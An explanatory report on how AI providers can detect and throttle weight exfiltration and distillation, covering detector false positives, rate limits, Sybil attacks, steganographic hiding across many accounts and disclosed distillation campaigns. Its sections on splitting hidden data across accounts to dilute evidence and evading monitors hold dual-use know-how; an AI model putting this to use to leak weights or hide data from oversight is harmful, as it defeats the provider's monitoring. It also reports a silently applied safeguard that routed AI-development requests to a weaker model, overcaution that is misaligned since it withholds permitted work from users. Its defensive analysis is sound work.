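A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it can still produce far more false alarms than true ones if few accounts are guilty. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its detector catches 90% of the guilty accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

| | Guilty accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
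| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 |

The detector flags about 1,090 accounts, but attackers use only 8% of them. If the provider closed them all, it would close 11 honest customers' accounts for every attacker's account.

The share of flagged accounts that are guilty depends heavily on how common attackers are. With 10,000 guilty accounts and the same detector, that share would be about 90%. A provider doesn't know the number of guilty accounts in advance, so it can't use the detector's error rates alone to judge how far to trust a flag. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% in the original example would raise the guilty share from 8% to 47%, but a stricter threshold usually misses more attackers.

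A second check can help more. If the provider applied another test with the same error rates to the 1,090 flagged accounts, it would be left with 81 guilty accounts and one innocent one. That assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, because an account like the shop with 50,000 product descriptions might fail both a test for repeated prompts and a test for sudden heavy use.

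Some response makes sense even at 8%, provided it is mild enough. If p is the chance that a flagged account is guilty, acting on the flag is worthwhile when

p × (harm prevented if guilty) > (1 − p) × (harm done if innocent)

At 8%, the harm prevented has to be at least 11 times the harm done. Closing an account could shut down an honest company's product, so it would rarely pass this test. Slowing the account for a day does much less damage and is easy to undo. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a two-stage system that screens conversations with Claude. More false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it sends a flagged exchange to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing it.

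Slowing an account doesn't make hidden weights harder to detect, either. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor gathers evidence from each reply. On Qwen3-32B, with 0.026 hidden bits per token, it needed a median of 85 replies to raise the alarm. If the provider cuts the account to a tenth of its speed, those 85 replies take ten times as long to arrive, but the thief gets no more data from them.

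Slowing an account gives the provider time to ask the customer what they are doing. Rinberg and colleagues recommend talking to customers and letting them appeal, especially because legitimate but unusual work can set off the detector.

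## How can a provider slow an account without cutting it off?

A provider already limits what every account can use, so slowing a suspected customer mostly means lowering that customer's limits. How much this hinders an attacker or hurts an honest customer depends on what counts toward the limits and how the provider enforces them.

### The token bucket

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the Claude API uses a token bucket, a method that also controls traffic in computer networks. The "tokens" in the name are units of permission rather than pieces of text, so it is clearer to call them credits. A limit on output could work like this:

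1. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B credits and starts full.
2. New credits flow in at a steady rate of r per minute. Once the bucket is full, any more overflow.
3. Each token that the model writes for the account uses up one credit.
4. When the bucket is empty, the account has to wait for new credits.

Over t minutes, an account can use the credits it started with and those that have flowed in since:

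output over t minutes ≤ B + rt

If B is 100,000 and r is 100,000 per minute, an account can receive 200,000 tokens in its first minute. If it keeps using its full allowance, it receives 100,000 per minute after that. Over days or weeks, the total depends almost entirely on r. To throttle an account, the provider lowers r, B or both.

### What the limits count

A limit on requests does little against exfiltration because one request can return a very long answer. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per answer for the company's most capable model, so a customer who sends one request a minute could receive up to 128,000 tokens a minute. A company that sorts emails might send thousands of requests a minute and get back one word for each. A tighter request limit would block that company long before it slowed an attacker who requests long answers.

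Anthropic counts output tokens as the model writes them. OpenAI has a single token limit, and counts each request as the larger of its estimated length and the maximum answer length the customer has set. A customer who allows for 10,000 tokens and receives 100 still uses up 10,000 of the limit. Google lists general limits on requests and input tokens for its Gemini API, but none on output tokens. It also limits some accounts' spending to $10 or $200 per ten minutes, which restricts output indirectly.

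These are the published limits for three models in December 2026, in tokens per minute. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Lowest standard tier | Middle tier | Highest standard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (output only) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (output only) | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's combined count) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 40,000,000 |

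Small accounts usually can't sustain these rates for long, because providers may also cap spending. Anthropic's monthly caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. If output costs $40 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's most capable model, $500 buys 12.5 million tokens. An account generating 100,000 tokens a minute would use them up in about two hours. Spread over a month, they average about 290 tokens a minute. For an account this small, the spending cap restricts exfiltration far more than the rate limit does, so throttling matters mainly for accounts with larger budgets.

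### From tokens to bits

A model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 2^17 tokens, or 131,072, it takes 17 bits to specify one of them, so a token can't carry more than 17 bits of hidden data. An account with a limit of 1,000 tokens a minute can then receive at most:

1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 17 bits = 24.5 million bits, or about 3 megabytes, a day

Stealing one terabyte of weights at that rate takes at least 327,000 account-days. A thief with one account would need almost 900 years, and a thief with 10,000 accounts would need 33 days. The same calculation for some of the published limits shows how little they were designed to prevent theft:

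| Tokens per minute | Most data per day | Account-days for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a throttled account) | 3 MB | 327,000 |
| 100,000 (Fable 5.2, lowest tier) | 306 MB | 3,270 |
| 800,000 (Fable 5.2, highest tier) | 2.4 GB | 408 |
| 40,000,000 (GPT-6 Astra, highest tier) | 122 GB | 8 |

The last row assumes the account spends its whole allowance on output. All the rows assume the thief chooses every token freely, which would turn the answers into gibberish. If the provider replays answers and keeps the thief below 0.08 bits per token, as Rinberg and colleagues estimate for one model, the throttled account can leak only about 14 kilobytes a day, and the terabyte takes about 70 million account-days. Compressing the weights 16-fold would divide any of these times by 16.

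The 17-bit ceiling applies only to the tokens. An intruder could also send data through the timing or length of replies, or through the model's internal scores if the API returns them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore advise providers to send replies at a steady pace, pad or trim them, and keep the scores private.

Distillers need useful text rather than hidden bits, and a limit of 1,000 tokens a minute still allows them 1.44 million tokens a day. At that rate, collecting the 3.3 million tokens in Xiao's 78 agent sessions would take a little over two days.

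### One account, several allowances

Slowing an account on one model may not slow it on others. Anthropic's lowest standard tier lists ten output limits for different models or groups of models, totaling 3.4 million tokens a minute. If the provider slowed only Fable 5.2, the account could still receive 3.3 million tokens a minute from the others. Those wouldn't suit a distiller who wants to copy the strongest model, but a weight thief can use any model whose server they control.

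Customers can also send large jobs in batches if they don't need immediate answers. Anthropic allows up to 100,000 requests in one batch and lists no limit on output tokens per minute for batches. OpenAI recommends batches to customers who want to process large collections without using up their ordinary limits. A throttle on a suspicious account should therefore cap its total output across every model and service.

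### Who feels the difference

Suppose a provider cuts an account's limit from 100,000 output tokens a minute to 1,000. The table shows how long each of three honest uses would take at minimum under each limit, ignoring any credits saved up in the bucket.

| Use | Output | At 100,000 a minute | At 1,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reading answers | 400 tokens a minute | No delay | No delay |
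| 50,000 product descriptions | 10 million tokens | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7 days |
| 20 software agents, 40,000 tokens each | 800,000 tokens | 8 minutes | 13 hours |

A person who reads 300 words a minute gets through about 400 tokens, so a cut to 1,000 tokens a minute leaves plenty of room for one reader. An office that shares one account would have more trouble, because that limit is enough for only two people reading continuously. If reasoning tokens count towards the limit, a model that writes 5,000 of them before answering could keep the reader waiting five minutes. The provider could leave these out of the count for a throttled account, since tokens that never reach the customer can't carry data out.

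The shop gets its product descriptions a week late, which may be only a nuisance. The company that runs agents is hurt most. An agent works through many steps in sequence, and somebody is often waiting for the result. If a job takes 13 hours instead of 8 minutes, the company's product has effectively stopped working, even though its account is still open.

The provider can reduce this harm by lowering r and leaving B alone. With a full bucket of 100,000 credits, one agent could finish a 40,000-token job without delay, and the bucket would then take 40 minutes to refill. An attacker who used everything could receive 1.54 million tokens on the first day, only 7% more than if the provider had also cut B to 1,000. (An attacker with many accounts would get that extra burst from each of them.)

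The provider can enforce the limit by refusing requests or by writing answers more slowly. OpenAI's software libraries automatically retry refused requests, but failed requests also count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so a badly written program that keeps resending can keep itself over the limit. Writing answers more slowly avoids refusals, but some programs give up on an answer that takes too long.

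### Four graded responses

Throttling is the mildest of four responses that Rinberg and colleagues suggest when a detector finds possible weight theft. The right choice depends on how serious and how frequent the warning signs are:

1. **Slow the output.** The provider throttles the users or systems involved and pairs this with identity checks.
2. **Quarantine machines.** It isolates servers or versions of the code that repeatedly produce suspicious output, then looks for altered software and unusual access.
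3. **Ask the users.** Staff contact the customers involved, who can explain their work or appeal.
4. **Escalate the incident.** If related alarms appear on separate systems, an incident team compares the users, chips and software versions involved to find the source.

Quarantine is the response that stops a weight thief, because it removes the compromised server, but it doesn't work against a distiller, who hasn't compromised a server.

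Rinberg and colleagues also mention limiting users or chips in proportion to the number of suspicious tokens they produce. They don't give a formula, but one possibility is:

new limit = normal limit × (normal share of odd tokens / this account's share)

The formula applies only if the account's share is above normal. Suppose the normal limit is 100,000 tokens a minute and one honest token in 10,000 looks odd. An account with one odd token in 1,000 would drop to 10,000 tokens a minute, and an account with one in 100 would drop to 1,000. In each case, at most ten odd tokens a minute get through, which at 17 bits each carry about 31 kilobytes a day. A thief who hides data in odd tokens therefore gains nothing by using more of them.

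The share is unreliable for an account with little traffic, since one odd token in a 500-token reply would cut the limit to a twentieth. The provider should pool many replies before calculating the share. The formula doesn't restrain a thief who hides data only in near-ties that pass the check, or a distiller, whose answers are genuine.

A provider can count odd tokens without having staff read everyone's conversations. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving each user a pseudonym that changes after a short period and reviewing an account more closely only if its count passes a threshold. But a patient thief could stay below the threshold in every period, and the changing pseudonyms would make it harder to add up an account's counts across periods.

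### Tightening and restoring the limit

A mistaken throttle does less harm if it ends by itself. For example, the provider could cut r to a tenth after each alarm, but never below 1,000 tokens a minute. It could then double r after every million output tokens that pass its checks, until r is back to normal.

Under this rule, a heavy user with a normal limit of 100,000 would recover from one false alarm in about 3 hours. Two alarms in quick succession would cut the limit to 1,000, and recovery would take about 33 hours of continuous use. An account that keeps setting off alarms before completing another million tokens would stay at the minimum.

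It is better to restore an account's limit after a number of clean tokens than after a number of clean days, because an attacker could wait out the days by leaving the account idle. Light users would regain their full limit slowly, but they would hardly notice because they need so few tokens.

Providers already use gradual limits to cope with sudden growth in traffic. Anthropic's "ramp limit" lets an organisation go one step above its highest recent usage each minute, up to its normal rate limit. The ramp limit falls after a quieter period, so a customer can't raise it by waiting. OpenAI tells customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. A hundredfold increase at that pace takes about three hours, which may be slow enough to protect the servers but leaves little time for an investigation.

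Anthropic also restricts some customers before it has any reason to suspect them. New organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as the account builds a history. The company says this is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

### Making suspicious users do more work

An older proposal was to make suspicious users do extra computation. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, required users to solve a puzzle before they could see a model's answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending for it that gives the whole string a hash with k leading zeros in binary. This takes an average of 2^k attempts, but the server can check the solution with one calculation.

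The difficulty of the puzzles depended on how much a user seemed to have learned about the model. To estimate this, Dziedzic and colleagues trained 50 or 250 "teacher" models and had them vote on each query. The more the teachers disagreed, the more information an answer was likely to reveal. Users got harder puzzles when the estimated total information revealed to them rose above what an honest user would have received after the same number of queries.

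The tests used small models that classify images. For one that read handwritten digits, 10,000 ordinary queries took 84 seconds with the defence and 74 without it. An attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated photographs needed almost six hours. But an attacker with realistic pictures of digits made 8,000 queries in 67 seconds instead of 59, and trained a copy that was 99.5% accurate. The defence thus slowed both the most effective attacker and an honest user by about 14%.

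A distiller who sends a language model realistic prompts would have the same advantage, and training dozens of teachers for a large language model would be very expensive. The provider also has to identify users to add up what each has learned. To deal with fake accounts, Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the required calculation for each query separately, but left this for future work. They also proposed replacing the calculation with a compulsory wait to save energy, which is close to ordinary throttling.

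### Should the customer know?

A provider might prefer not to tell a customer that it has slowed their account. An attacker who notices the slowdown can move to another account, or experiment to find out what triggered it. But honest customers who don't know about the restriction can't appeal, and may spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

Anthropic faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard for requests to help develop advanced AI models. The case didn't involve stolen weights, distillation or rate limits. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the safeguard could send such requests to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document but did not notify users when it happened.

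After AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now openly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusing a request. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

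Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation for the original decision. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and a robust safeguard takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

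The argument for secrecy is weaker for throttling than it was for Fable 5, because users can measure tokens per minute but may not be able to tell that a weaker model wrote an answer. Anthropic's API also reports an account's current limit and remaining allowance with its responses. To hide a throttle, Anthropic would have to remove or falsify this information, and a careful attacker would still notice the slowdown.

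A provider could tell the customer that it has lowered the limit, when the limit is due to rise and how to appeal, while keeping its detector's exact scores and thresholds private. Suspected weight theft may justify a short delay, since a warning could prompt the intruder to erase evidence. The provider could start examining the servers before it changes the account's limit.

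## Why do per-account limits fail against an attacker with many accounts?

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, and Douceur showed that a system can do little to prevent this without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

### What Douceur proved

Douceur's proof assumes a network that favours the defender. Every message reaches every computer within a known time, no computer can block another's messages, and encryption works. An honest computer presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as it can. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on the real internet.

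Without a trusted authority, a computer can accept a newcomer only by testing it directly or by relying on previously accepted identities to vouch for it. Douceur found problems with both methods.

A test for false identities has to require some resource, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large file. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass it 50 times at once. Timing matters even more, because if the tests happen one after another, a computer that has finished one puzzle can start the next, and a single attacker can create any number of identities. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored file, which forces the attacker to set aside disk space for every false identity. However, honest participants also have to give up most of their disks.

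Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a computer accepts any newcomer vouched for by 10 accepted identities, an attacker who gets 10 identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get false identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker can present one identity to 10 honest participants, then another to the next 10, until 1,000 honest participants have vouched for 100 false identities.

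These methods would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone ran their tests at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers by approach and found no general solution. Resource tests were the most common proposal, despite Douceur's result.

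The remaining option is an authority that vouches for each identity. Douceur points out that some systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates those addresses. If that organisation changes its allocation rules, the network may lose its protection even though its own software hasn't changed.

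An AI provider's sign-up checks have the same strengths and weaknesses. An attacker can use one computer to solve the sign-up puzzles for many accounts, one after another. A monthly fee is more like the storage test, because the attacker has to keep paying for every account. Checking a phone number or payment card relies on an outside authority, so the check depends on how carefully the phone company or bank issues them.

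### More accounts, same output

An attacker who wants to receive output at a total rate R, when each account can receive at most r, needs this many accounts:

N = R / r

Halving the per-account limit doubles the number of accounts an attacker needs but doesn't reduce the total they can extract. Suppose a distiller wants 100 million tokens a day and the provider limits each account to 1,000 tokens a minute, or 1.44 million a day. The distiller needs 70 accounts. If the provider cuts the limit to 500 tokens a minute, the distiller needs 139. The lower limit raises the cost of the attack only by the price of 69 more accounts.

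The same applies to weight theft. Moving one terabyte of weights through accounts limited to 1,000 tokens a minute takes at least 327,000 account-days. With 20,000 accounts, that is 16 days, or one day if the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control up to 200,000 accounts.

These times are the shortest possible because they assume each token carries the full 17 bits of stolen data. Real hidden channels carry much less. The table shows how long the theft would take with 20,000 throttled accounts if the thief hid less data in each token. The middle row uses Brown and colleagues' figure of 5 bits per word, and the last row uses the limit that Rinberg and colleagues estimate for replayed answers.

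| Hidden data per token | One terabyte | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 17 bits | 16 days | 1 day |
| 3.75 bits | 74 days | 5 days |
| 0.08 bits | 9.5 years | 7 months |

The slowdown from replayed answers is harder for the thief to undo than a tighter rate limit. The thief would need more than 4 million accounts to bring the time for the theft back down to one day.

The example also assumes, in the provider's favor, that all 20,000 accounts are already throttled. An ordinary account with a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute can receive as many tokens as 100 throttled accounts. If the provider missed 200 of the 20,000, the thief could finish in about half the time, as long as those 200 accounts had high enough spending caps.

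### Less evidence in each account

Splitting activity across accounts also makes the attacker harder to detect. Suppose a provider replays answers and knows that rounding makes one honest token in 10,000 look odd. It expects about 100 odd tokens in every million, with a standard deviation (the typical variation due to chance) of about 10, the square root of 100. An account with 200 odd tokens in a million is 10 standard deviations above the expected number, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

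Now suppose the thief splits the same million tokens over 100 accounts. Each account receives 10,000 tokens, of which the provider expects one to be odd, with a standard deviation of one. The thief's accounts average two odd tokens each, only one standard deviation above normal.

In general, the strength of the evidence is:

strength = (extra odd tokens) / √(expected odd tokens)

The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the amount of traffic examined. With 100 times as much traffic of the same kind, the top of this fraction grows 100-fold and the bottom grows 10-fold, so the evidence is 10 times as strong.

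Evidence of one standard deviation is almost useless for identifying the thief's accounts. Suppose the service has 10,000 accounts of this size, 100 of which belong to the thief. If the provider flags every account with at least two odd tokens, it will flag about 59 of the thief's accounts and 2,600 honest ones. If it raises the threshold to at least six, it will flag about six honest accounts and only one or two of the thief's.

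The provider can recover the lost evidence by pooling the thief's 100 accounts, which together still have 200 odd tokens where the provider expects 100, an excess of 10 standard deviations. But pooling all the traffic doesn't work. Among the service's 100 million tokens, the provider would expect 10,000 odd ones, with a standard deviation of 100, and would find about 10,100. That excess is only about one standard deviation, so honest customers' random variation hides the thief almost as well as splitting did.

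The pool doesn't have to be perfect, however. If each of the thief's accounts gives evidence of one standard deviation, a pool of m accounts that includes k of the thief's has a strength of k/√m:

| Accounts in the pool | Thief's accounts among them | Strength in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 7 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 400 | 100 | 5 |
| 10,000 (the whole service) | 100 | 1 |

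The provider would still have strong evidence if it found half of the thief's accounts, or found all of them along with three times as many honest ones.

The provider can't find the thief's accounts by looking for those with many odd tokens, though. Even if all 10,000 accounts were honest, the 100 with the most odd tokens would have more than 400 in total, more than twice the thief's 200. The provider needs an independent reason to group accounts, such as a shared payment card.

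Watching each account for longer would also help, since an account that has received a million tokens provides as much evidence as the original unsplit account. But by then the thief may have finished or replaced the account. A distiller benefits from splitting in the same way when the provider relies on weak signs in the distiller's prompts, because each account shows fewer of them.

### Hiding data across many carriers

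Researchers studying hidden messages in pictures worked on this problem long before language models. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) describes a hypothetical criminal who hides data in some of the photographs on a computer. Investigators have a program that estimates how full of hidden data each picture is, but it wrongly reports hidden data in some pictures that have none. They need to decide whether the collection as a whole contains anything hidden. An API provider is in the investigators' position when an attacker splits a theft across many accounts, with each account corresponding to a picture.

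Ker's criminal has N pictures of equal capacity and wants to use a fixed share B of the total. He can put a little data in every picture or fill a few completely. The better choice depends on how the investigators combine their estimates:

- If they count the pictures with estimates above zero, he should fill a few pictures, because the count treats a full picture the same as a slightly suspicious one.
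- If they average the estimates, it makes no difference how he spreads the data.
- If they use a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the estimates fit "nothing hidden" and the most plausible pattern of hiding, he should spread a very small amount over all the pictures but pack a larger amount into a few.

Ker found this surprising, since it seems natural to spread hidden data thinly. For a weight thief, this means that using more accounts is safer if the provider judges each account separately, but not always if the provider can pool them.

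With all three methods, the investigators' reliability depends mainly on N × B², if very large errors in the estimates are rare. To keep the same risk with 100 times as many pictures, the criminal has to cut B to a tenth, so he can hide only 10 times as much data in total. The safe amount grows with the square root of the number of pictures, a result now called the square-root law.

Ker tested this on 14,000 photographs, using batches of up to 4,000. Detection was still unreliable with 10 pictures when the hidden data took up 1% of their capacity, and with 1,000 pictures when it took up 0.1%. N × B² is the same in both cases. Adding more pictures beyond these points quickly made detection much more reliable.

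The law shows how much linking accounts would limit a thief who splits the theft among them. If the provider examines each account separately, each can carry its own safe amount, so 20,000 accounts can safely carry 20,000 times as much as one. If the provider can link and pool them all, they can safely carry only √20,000 times as much as one, or about 141 times. Linking would therefore cut the thief's safe total by a factor of about 141.

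The law also makes compression more valuable to the thief. If the amount of data the thief can safely hide grows with the square root of the traffic, the traffic needed grows with the square of the data, so compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce the traffic needed 256-fold. In Brown and colleagues' formula, the same compression cuts the time only 16-fold because the share of output that can carry hidden data is fixed.

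In practice, pooling also adds up the detector's small errors. Ker found that for some kinds of pictures, the program overestimated by an average of 0.5% of capacity. This hardly matters for one picture, but over thousands it looks the same as a criminal filling every picture to 0.5%. An AI provider that pools all its traffic would have the same problem. In the example above, the thief raises the whole service's share of odd tokens by 1%. A software update that raised the rate in honest traffic from 1 to 1.01 per 10,000 would have the same effect, and checking more traffic wouldn't show which had happened.

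### What the square-root law assumes

The law applies only if hiding data changes the statistics of the output. In perfect steganography, output with hidden data has exactly the same statistics as ordinary output (Ker, 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*). No detector can then find the data, however much output it pools, and the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the traffic. But the sender must know the exact statistics of ordinary output, which is unlikely ever to be possible for pictures and other digital media, according to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009).

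A thief with a language model can hide data much better by using the model's probabilities to choose tokens that look like random draws. Rinberg and colleagues note that such methods can hide almost as many bits as the randomness of the text allows. A provider that looked only at the text could pool a billion answers without finding any sign of the hidden data.

Replaying answers with the original random seed removes most of this freedom. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding leaves the next token undecided at only about 2% of positions, so a thief who could choose freely between two tokens at each of these could send 0.02 bits per token. A thief who could imitate honest rounding perfectly might use this channel without a trace, and pooling wouldn't help. Even so, 20,000 throttled accounts would need about 2.4 years to carry a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold.

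The simplest mathematical proof also assumes that a picture is a series of independent random bits. The 2009 paper allows each element to depend on the one before it, but still assumes that the hidden changes are independent of each other. That last assumption doesn't fit text from a language model well, because changing one word affects everything the model writes after it. Ker also showed that unless the sender and receiver share a secret key that grows in proportion to the hidden data, a detector with unlimited computing power can find that data.

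Experiments support the law outside these assumptions. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), results from four detection methods followed it closely. However, the law describes large collections, and small ones may behave differently. *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* (2023) predicts that with some kinds of pictures, a sender should avoid spreading data over too few of them. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, describes the law as a rule of thumb, which seems the right way to use it here because these experiments tested pictures rather than chatbot answers.

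### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting the theft across many accounts doesn't reduce the number of tokens the attacker has to buy. At $40 per million output tokens, the price used earlier for OpenAI's most capable model, stealing a terabyte of weights would cost about $19 million even at 17 bits per token. Compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce this to $1.2 million. At 0.08 bits per token, stealing the compressed weights would cost $250 million. The attacker could pay less by using a cheaper model on a compromised server, or make other people pay by taking over their accounts.

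The attacker also has to pay for accounts and keep replacing the ones the provider closes. If the provider closes 5% of them each day, keeping 20,000 open means creating 1,000 new ones daily. Even if the provider closes accounts slowly, it makes a long attack more expensive.

The attacker also has to coordinate the accounts. In a weight theft, the compromised server has to send a different piece of the weights to each account, and the outside partner has to put the pieces in order. If the provider closes an account before its piece arrives, the server must resend that piece through another account. A distiller has an easier job because each answer is useful by itself, but still has to divide the prompts among the accounts and collect the answers.

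Accounts that work through the same list of questions at the same hours are easy to recognise as a group. An attacker can make them look unrelated by varying their schedules and adding ordinary-looking requests. These extra requests use up part of each account's limit, so if half of the output is filler, the attacker needs twice as many accounts.

An attacker who opens more accounts is also more likely to be exposed. Suppose each sign-up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the attacker. The chance of being exposed at least once is then about 1% with 100 accounts and 86% with 20,000.

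When one account is discovered, the number of others the attacker loses depends on what the accounts have in common. If each has its own payment card, phone number and internet address, the attacker may lose only that one. Sharing these details between accounts is cheaper but riskier. If the attacker spreads 20,000 accounts over 200 payment cards, each card links 100 accounts. In the earlier example, linking 100 accounts was enough to raise the evidence from one standard deviation back to 10.

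## What have known campaigns shown about account splitting?

AI companies have reported several campaigns in which one customer seems to have used hundreds or thousands of accounts. In all of them, the customer was collecting a model's answers for distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and US government agencies have described distillation, and none has reported weights being stolen this way. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a successful weight thief would go unnoticed and a provider that caught one might not disclose it. But both kinds of attacker need a lot of output that nobody can trace to a single customer, so the distillation campaigns show the kind of account network a weight thief could plausibly set up.

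### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (each presumably one request and its answer).

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading the load across accounts to get more output, avoid interruptions and escape detection. The campaign targeted reasoning, but it also sought answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects.

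Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, on subjects such as coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. It used hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes, which made it harder to see that the accounts were connected.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller that already has working accounts can evidently switch targets quickly.

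The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but this figure is misleading because the companies used their accounts so differently. Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts averaged between 3,400 exchanges each, if there were 999 of them, and 17,000, if there were 200. Even the lower number is five times the overall average. The other two companies' accounts must have averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the 670 exchanges could have been spread over a week or a year.

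Other American companies had similar complaints. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. One busy account could send that many, so not every campaign needs thousands of accounts.

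### Alibaba and the larger campaigns of 2026

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on June 10, 2026. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day if every account was active for all 45 days.

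In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much larger figure for Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million of the 151 million were missing from the June count, so either the campaign grew after the letter or Anthropic later recognised more of the earlier traffic.

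Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from just over 3,500 accounts. Having spare accounts ready seems to have mattered more to Alibaba than using as many as possible at once.

Anthropic describes several smaller campaigns in the same report. It says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

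According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded selected customers' requests. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times as many as in the February disclosure. The phone maker Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own models and later sent them to Claude to produce training data. Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) used only 273 accounts to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.

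Forwarding real customers' questions makes distillation harder to detect, because each account sends few requests and, as *The Limits of Query Monitoring* showed, a monitor can't identify a distiller whose requests match normal traffic. Anthropic still found Moonshot's campaign, possibly because Moonshot also wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, and getting it took extra requests that no ordinary customer would send.

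### Four prompts from each user

OpenAI's disclosure of September 30, 2026 describes traffic spread much more thinly across users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that low-level activity began on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation.

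These users may have sent other prompts, since OpenAI counted only those that fitted the pattern. But no rate limit that lets people use ChatGPT normally would stop someone from sending four prompts. OpenAI could identify the users by their requests, which all used the same flaw to try to get the model to reveal its protected reasoning. The flaw let them carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another. OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the flaw, so new accounts couldn't use it.

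新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article about OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts together, closing thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. The number rose noticeably in the summer of 2026. At that pace, OpenAI could be closing as many accounts in a week or two as Anthropic counted in its entire February disclosure.

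### How hard did each account work?

The table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day, assuming every account stayed active throughout the period. Several of the published counts are minimums or approximations.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
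| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
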